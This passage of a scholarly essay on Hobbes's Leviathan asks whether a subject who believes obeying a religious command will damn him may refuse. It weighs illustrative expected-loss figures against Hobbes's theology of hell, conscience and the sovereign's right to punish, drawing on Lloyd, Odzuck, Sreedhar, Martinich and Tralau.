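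Some made-up figures illustrate the choice. Suppose the man counts execution as a loss of 100 and expects a 90 per cent chance of it if he refuses. Refusing then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Suppose he also counts damnation as a loss of 10,000 and thinks he risks it only by obeying. If he puts the chance that obeying will damn him at *p*, obeying has an expected loss of 10,000 × *p*. Refusing is the prudent choice when that is more than 90, which happens once *p* is above 0.9 per cent. So he should refuse even if he is unconvinced and gives his preacher only a one per cent chance of being right.

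| Cost of damnation | Refuse if *p* is above this, when execution is 90% likely | Refuse if *p* is above this, when execution is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 10% |
| 200 | 45% | 50% |
| 80 | Never refuse | Never refuse |

The king gains little by catching more offenders. If damnation counts as a loss of 10,000, making execution certain raises the probability of damnation above which the subject will disobey only from 0.9 to 1 per cent. If endless torment is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every earthly penalty.

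Hobbes therefore tries to change what the man believes. He lowers *p* by reducing the faith that salvation requires to one article. He also argues that disobeying the sovereign breaks God's law, so the man has reason to fear damnation if he refuses. Suppose the man puts the chance that obeying will damn him at 3 per cent and the chance that refusing will at 2.5 per cent. Only the 0.5 per cent difference counts, and since that is below 0.9 per cent, he should obey. Comparing the two risks works even if hell is infinitely bad, because he should then choose whichever course is less likely to lead there.

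S. A. Lloyd's *Ideals as Interests in Hobbes's Leviathan* (1992) centres on people like this man. Lloyd argues that people have "transcendent interests", such as doing their duty to God, for which they will sacrifice their lives. Threats cannot move them, so Hobbes had to show that their own religious interests gave them reason to obey, which explains why he spent half of *Leviathan* on religion. He also knew that people sometimes value other things above survival. He says in chapter 15 that most men would rather risk their lives than go without revenge, and in *De Cive* that a son would rather die than live in infamy for having executed his father.

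Lloyd's reading explains why the man will refuse better than a reading based on fear of death does. But the remedy she describes is persuasion, which has failed in his case. The king can still teach the next generation differently. Hobbes thought this fairly easy, since he says in chapter 30 that common people's minds are "like clean paper" unless powerful men or their teachers have already written on them.

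### Reducing hell to a second death

Hobbes also tried to make damnation less terrible. *Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* (2011) suggests that he may not have worked out his theory of hell before he wrote *Leviathan*. The frontispiece of *De Cive* shows a traditional Last Judgment, with seemingly ordinary demons torturing the damned and throwing them into the fire.

In chapter 38, Hobbes lists the places where Scripture seems to put the damned: in a bottomless pit, under water with the giants who drowned in the Flood, in a burning lake like the one at Sodom, or in darkness like the plague of Egypt. The word Gehenna comes from a valley near Jerusalem where people burned rubbish. Since nobody takes all these descriptions literally, he concludes that hellfire is a metaphor. He takes Satan to be a title for any earthly enemy of the Church.

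The punishment Hobbes leaves for the wicked is finite. They will rise from the dead on earth, grieve at the happiness they have lost, and suffer the kind of bodily pain that people suffer under cruel rulers. Then they will die a second time, permanently. Hobbes accepts that the fire is everlasting, but says he can find no text in which any individual lives in it forever. In chapter 44 he suggests that the wicked may marry and have children after the resurrection, so that there will always be new sinners to punish in the fire. In the Latin edition he says that the reprobate will rise only to a second death.

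Hobbes clearly thought this was a lighter punishment. *Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* notes that in 1643 he rejected Thomas White's claim that annihilation would be worse than eternal torment. In the example, the lighter punishment might reduce the harm of damnation from 10,000 to 200, and refusing would then make sense only if the man thought damnation at least 45 per cent likely.

The change weakens the man's reason to disobey less than this suggests, because Hobbes kept eternal life as a reward, though he moved it from heaven to earth. If the man values everlasting happiness at 10,000, he loses 10,000 by forfeiting it, even if his second death is painless. Hobbes had warned that rewards greater than life were as dangerous as punishments greater than death.

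Fear of hell can also help the king. Hobbes says in chapter 42 that civil power depends partly on "the fear they have of punishment in another world". If the man thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that disobeying will damn him, a hell that counts as a loss of 10,000 adds 200 to his expected loss from disobeying, which is more than execution adds. If hell counts as a loss of only 200, it adds 4. Weakening the threat of hell made sense only if preachers were more likely to use it against kings than for them, and after the 1640s Hobbes had good reason to think so.

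*Hell and Anxiety in Hobbes's Leviathan* also argues that Hobbes did not expect people to accept his theology. He hoped they would begin to wonder whether hell existed and what it was like, instead of worrying whether they would go there. They would end up with a vague belief they preferred not to examine.

This fits Hobbes's caution in presenting the doctrine, which he says he only proposes while he waits for the war to settle who has authority over doctrine. But doubt alone would not make a careful man obey. If he thinks the loss from damnation is equally likely to be 200 or 10,000, the expected loss is 5,100, and he should still refuse once *p* is above about 1.8 per cent. The strategy would work on people who had stopped thinking about hell, but this man thinks about it constantly.

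### The argument that he may justly refuse

The man can build a defence from Hobbes's own premises.

1. Chapter 21 says that a subject keeps his liberty in everything "the right whereof cannot by covenant be transferred".
2. Chapter 14 says that people always act voluntarily for some good to themselves. There are therefore some rights that nobody can have meant to give up, whatever words he used, and one of them is the right to resist someone who is trying to kill him.
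3. Chapter 38 says that eternal torment is a greater punishment than natural death.
4. So nobody can have meant to promise obedience to a command that would damn him.

Hobbes supports the conclusion in chapter 43, where he calls it madness to obey such a command. He also says in chapter 16 that madmen cannot authorize anything, so it would be odd if a valid commission included a promise that only a madman would keep.

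The founding agreement, in which each subject authorizes all the sovereign's actions, is an obstacle to the second step. Odzuck (2024), in *The puzzle of the sovereign's smile*, defends the step as a rule for interpreting that agreement. Hobbes says that a person makes such a promise to secure his life, so if the promise seems to defeat that purpose, we must suppose that he did not mean it that way. Odzuck concludes that authorization is conditional in effect, although its wording is unconditional. She is replying to scholars such as Martinich, who thinks that chapters 17 and 21 contradict each other.

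Martinich's objection is not decisive, since Hobbes explains in chapter 21 how the two fit together. By allowing the sovereign to kill me, he says, "I am not bound to kill myself when he commands me". According to Odzuck, Susanne Sreedhar similarly separates authorizing an act from being obliged to obey. This distinction suits the convinced subject well, since he owns the king's order, as every subject does, and cannot accuse the king of injustice for giving it, but he need not carry it out.

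In *Hobbes on Resistance* (2010), Sreedhar argues that subjects' liberties extend beyond defending themselves against immediate death. She derives these liberties from Hobbes's rules about covenants, without relying on the claim that everyone fears death above all. One rule is that a covenant cannot bind people to do what nobody could reasonably expect of them, and nobody could expect a man to damn himself. Another is that subjects give up only what peace requires. This second rule gives less help to a subject who fears damnation, because Hobbes thinks a single public worship helps to keep the peace and leaves the sovereign to judge what peace requires.

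Odzuck's rule covers only self-preservation, by which she means preserving the living body. A man who refuses to kneel and dies on the scaffold has not preserved his body. But Hobbes's own theology supports a reply. In *Leviathan*, eternal life is life in a body on earth, and damnation ends in bodily death, so someone who accepts execution to avoid damnation is trying to live longer. In chapter 27, Hobbes excuses people who break the law under threat of immediate death, partly because breaking it gains them time to live. The convinced subject can reason the same way, except that he gains the most time by refusing to obey.

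He can also appeal to Hobbes's rule that a subject may refuse a dangerous order unless refusing defeats the purpose for which people set up the sovereign, which one man standing during mass will hardly do. Odzuck says that refusal is always possible if it serves self-preservation. This is too strong, since Hobbes obliges everyone who can bear arms to fight when the commonwealth needs them all, whatever their chances of surviving. By the same rule, the convinced subject could lose this defence if thousands of others joined him.

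### The argument that he must obey

Hobbes would first deny that obeying will damn the subject, because the subject keeps his saving faith when he kneels as commanded. The test in chapter 43 applies to a command that "cannot be obeyed, without being damned to eternal death". In stating it, Hobbes does not mention commands that a subject wrongly believes he would be damned for obeying.

Hobbes's denial that obeying can damn a subject is more convincing for a single act, such as kneeling once, than for a policy. Hobbes thinks that faith comes from listening to teachers, so a law that sends a Christian every week to hear arguments against Christ exposes him to the ordinary causes of unbelief. After ten years he may no longer believe the one necessary article, so on Hobbes's principles his fear of obeying such a law may not be mistaken. Hobbes comes close to admitting this in chapter 42, where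 he says that a Christian would "tempt God too much" by choosing a king who he knows will use terror and persuasion to make him violate his faith.

Suppose, though, that the man is wrong to think obeying will damn him. In chapter 21, Hobbes lets a subject disobey an order to go without medicine or anything else "without which he cannot live". Imagine that the king bans a remedy that every physician thinks worthless, and a sick man is certain he will die without it. He has to obey if the liberty depends on whether he really needs the remedy, but not if it depends on what he could have meant to give up when he submitted, because he would no more have agreed to go without that remedy than without food. Hobbes justifies the liberty by what people can have meant, and this favours the mistaken believer as well as the mistaken patient.

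But Hobbes rejects this extension in chapter 27. He says that fear justifies breaking the law only if it is fear of bodily harm that a person can see no other way to escape. He says that people who break the law because they fear spirits, whether from superstition or from trust in other people's dreams and visions, commit a crime and are not excused by their fear.

The convinced subject can object that he fears God's judgment, not ghosts, and that damnation is a bodily harm on Hobbes's account. Hobbes would probably answer that the subject's belief about what God will punish comes, like a belief in ghosts, from a preacher's word or his own imagination. The passage is the clearest evidence that Hobbes did not mean the true liberties to cover this subject.

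Hobbes had good reason to draw the line there. If a belief could create a liberty, a man could free himself from any law by changing his mind about God. Hobbes says in chapter 42 that a subject "is no competent judge" of the danger to religion from tolerating a heathen or mistaken prince. The sick man's belief about his remedy raises the same problem on a smaller scale, since few people's remedies are illegal and people rarely form parties around them.

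So Hobbes's reasons for the true liberties support more liberties than he was willing to grant. To exclude this man, he needs to say that subjects gave up their judgment about what will damn them but kept their judgment about what will kill them. This is harder to accept because damnation is the greater danger.

### Private and public conscience

The man will say that his conscience forbids him to kneel. Hobbes thinks the word "conscience" gives his opinion more authority than it deserves. In chapter 7 of *Leviathan*, he says that people were originally said to be conscious of a fact when they knew it together, and so could be witnesses for one another. Later they applied the word to private knowledge of their own actions and thoughts. Finally, people who loved their own new opinions called those conscience too, so that it would seem wrong to change or oppose them.

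For Hobbes, conscience is only judgment, and it can be mistaken. He accepts in chapter 29 that a man under no civil law sins whenever he acts against his conscience, because he has no other rule to follow. A subject has another rule, the law, which is "the public conscience, by which he hath already undertaken to be guided". If subjects followed their private consciences instead, Hobbes says, they would obey the sovereign only as far as they saw fit.

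Hobbes calls it seditious to teach that acting against private conscience is always a sin. He can reject that doctrine and still hold that such an act is sometimes a sin, and the opening of chapter 27 suggests that it may be. There he says that contempt for a lawgiver is a sin, as is breaking his law. A man who kneels while believing that God forbids it seems to treat God with contempt, even if God has forbidden nothing.

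The other statement is in chapter 12 of *De Cive*, next to the case of the soldier in an unjust war. Hobbes says there that a man sins when he does what he believes to be his own sin and not another's. The convinced subject believes that kneeling is his own sin, so by this rule he sins if he obeys. In *Leviathan* Hobbes drops the distinction and relies on the public conscience.

Hobbes could fairly answer that a man who kneels in terror does not despise God, and that God accepts the will for the deed. But the same reasoning applies to the man who refuses. Chapter 43 says that whoever sincerely desires to fulfil God's commandments "hath all the obedience necessary" for salvation. Someone who dies because he mistakenly thinks God forbids him to kneel surely has that desire. If he also believes in Christ, he meets both of Hobbes's conditions for salvation, even if his refusal was unjust. This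 weakens the argument Hobbes needed to persuade such a man to kneel, that he risks his soul by disobeying.

Martinich's *The Two Gods of Leviathan* (1992) takes Hobbes's religion to be sincere, and holds that the laws of nature bind people because God commands them. On this reading, the man and Hobbes disagree about God's will. The man believes that God forbids him to kneel, while Hobbes believes that God tells the man to obey the king. This makes Hobbes's demand easier to understand, but the man can't act on a divine command that he does not believe God has given.

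Tralau (2011) argues in *Hobbes contra Liberty of Conscience* that Hobbes doesn't protect even freedom of thought. He claims that Hobbes describes conscience as both private and public, and uses the inconsistency to suggest that subjects may dissent while making dissent impossible. Tralau is right that a subject who accepts the whole theory can never appeal to conscience against a law. But Hobbes does not think that calling the law a public conscience changes anyone's mind. If it did, he would not have needed to warn sovereigns about people who think that obedience will harm them.

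One remark in chapter 22 leaves some room for the convinced subject's fear. Hobbes explains there why nobody may protest against the decrees of a sovereign assembly, and says that the sovereign's command justifies whatever it orders as far as the subject is concerned, "though not so always in the sight of God". He probably means that God may condemn a decree that no subject may challenge. He does not say whether God may also condemn the subject who carries it out, which is what the convinced subject wants to know.

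### Whether the king may punish him

Even if the man refuses without injustice, the king may put him to death. Hobbes says in chapter 21 that a soldier may in many cases refuse to fight without injustice, although his sovereign has "right enough to punish his refusal with death". His biblical example is Jephthah, who sacrificed his daughter. Hobbes says that someone in her position had the liberty to do the action for which she died, but that her death did her no injury. In *De Cive* he explains that a subject's right to refuse a shameful order does not reduce the ruler's right to kill those who refuse.

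A liberty to refuse would matter to this man even if it did not protect him from execution. If his refusal is unjust, he breaks his covenant and therefore God's law, so he has something to repent of before he dies, whereas if it is just, he dies with a clear conscience. In both cases he may resist the executioner, because Hobbes lets the guilty as well as the innocent defend their lives.

A group of such men would have a more dangerous liberty. Hobbes says in chapter 21 that if many people have together committed a capital crime for which each expects to die, they may "join together, and assist, and defend one another". They may not begin a rebellion, but they may fight for their lives once they face execution. If a hundred members of a congregation refuse to kneel on pain of death, the rule seems to allow them to take up arms. Hobbes adds that an offer of pardon ends this liberty. That works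 with ordinary criminals, who want to live, but a king who pardons the congregation on condition that they kneel is demanding the one thing they are willing to die to avoid. Hobbes does not say whether they lose the liberty by refusing such a pardon. This case gives some support to Bramhall's charge that *Leviathan* was a rebel's catechism.

A king can have the right to punish and still be unwise to use it. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that punishment should aim at future good and not look to past harm. In the example, the death penalty does not deter people who count damnation as a loss of 10,000 and think obeying carries more than a 0.9 per cent chance of it, because they will refuse anyway. It can still deter people with weaker convictions and those who only pretend to be convinced. The king has to decide whether deterring them is worth killing the sincere, and he answers for this only to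 God.

Odzuck reads the theory of authorization as partly a warning to the sovereign. Sovereignty lasts only while it protects people, so a ruler who wants to keep it should avoid giving his subjects reasons to rebel. She sees this advice in the almost friendly smile of the giant on the frontispiece of *Leviathan*. It applies easily to a king who orders his subjects to kneel when they are convinced that kneeling will damn them. He can ignore a few such subjects without much risk, but if there are many, he may lose his throne by giving the order.
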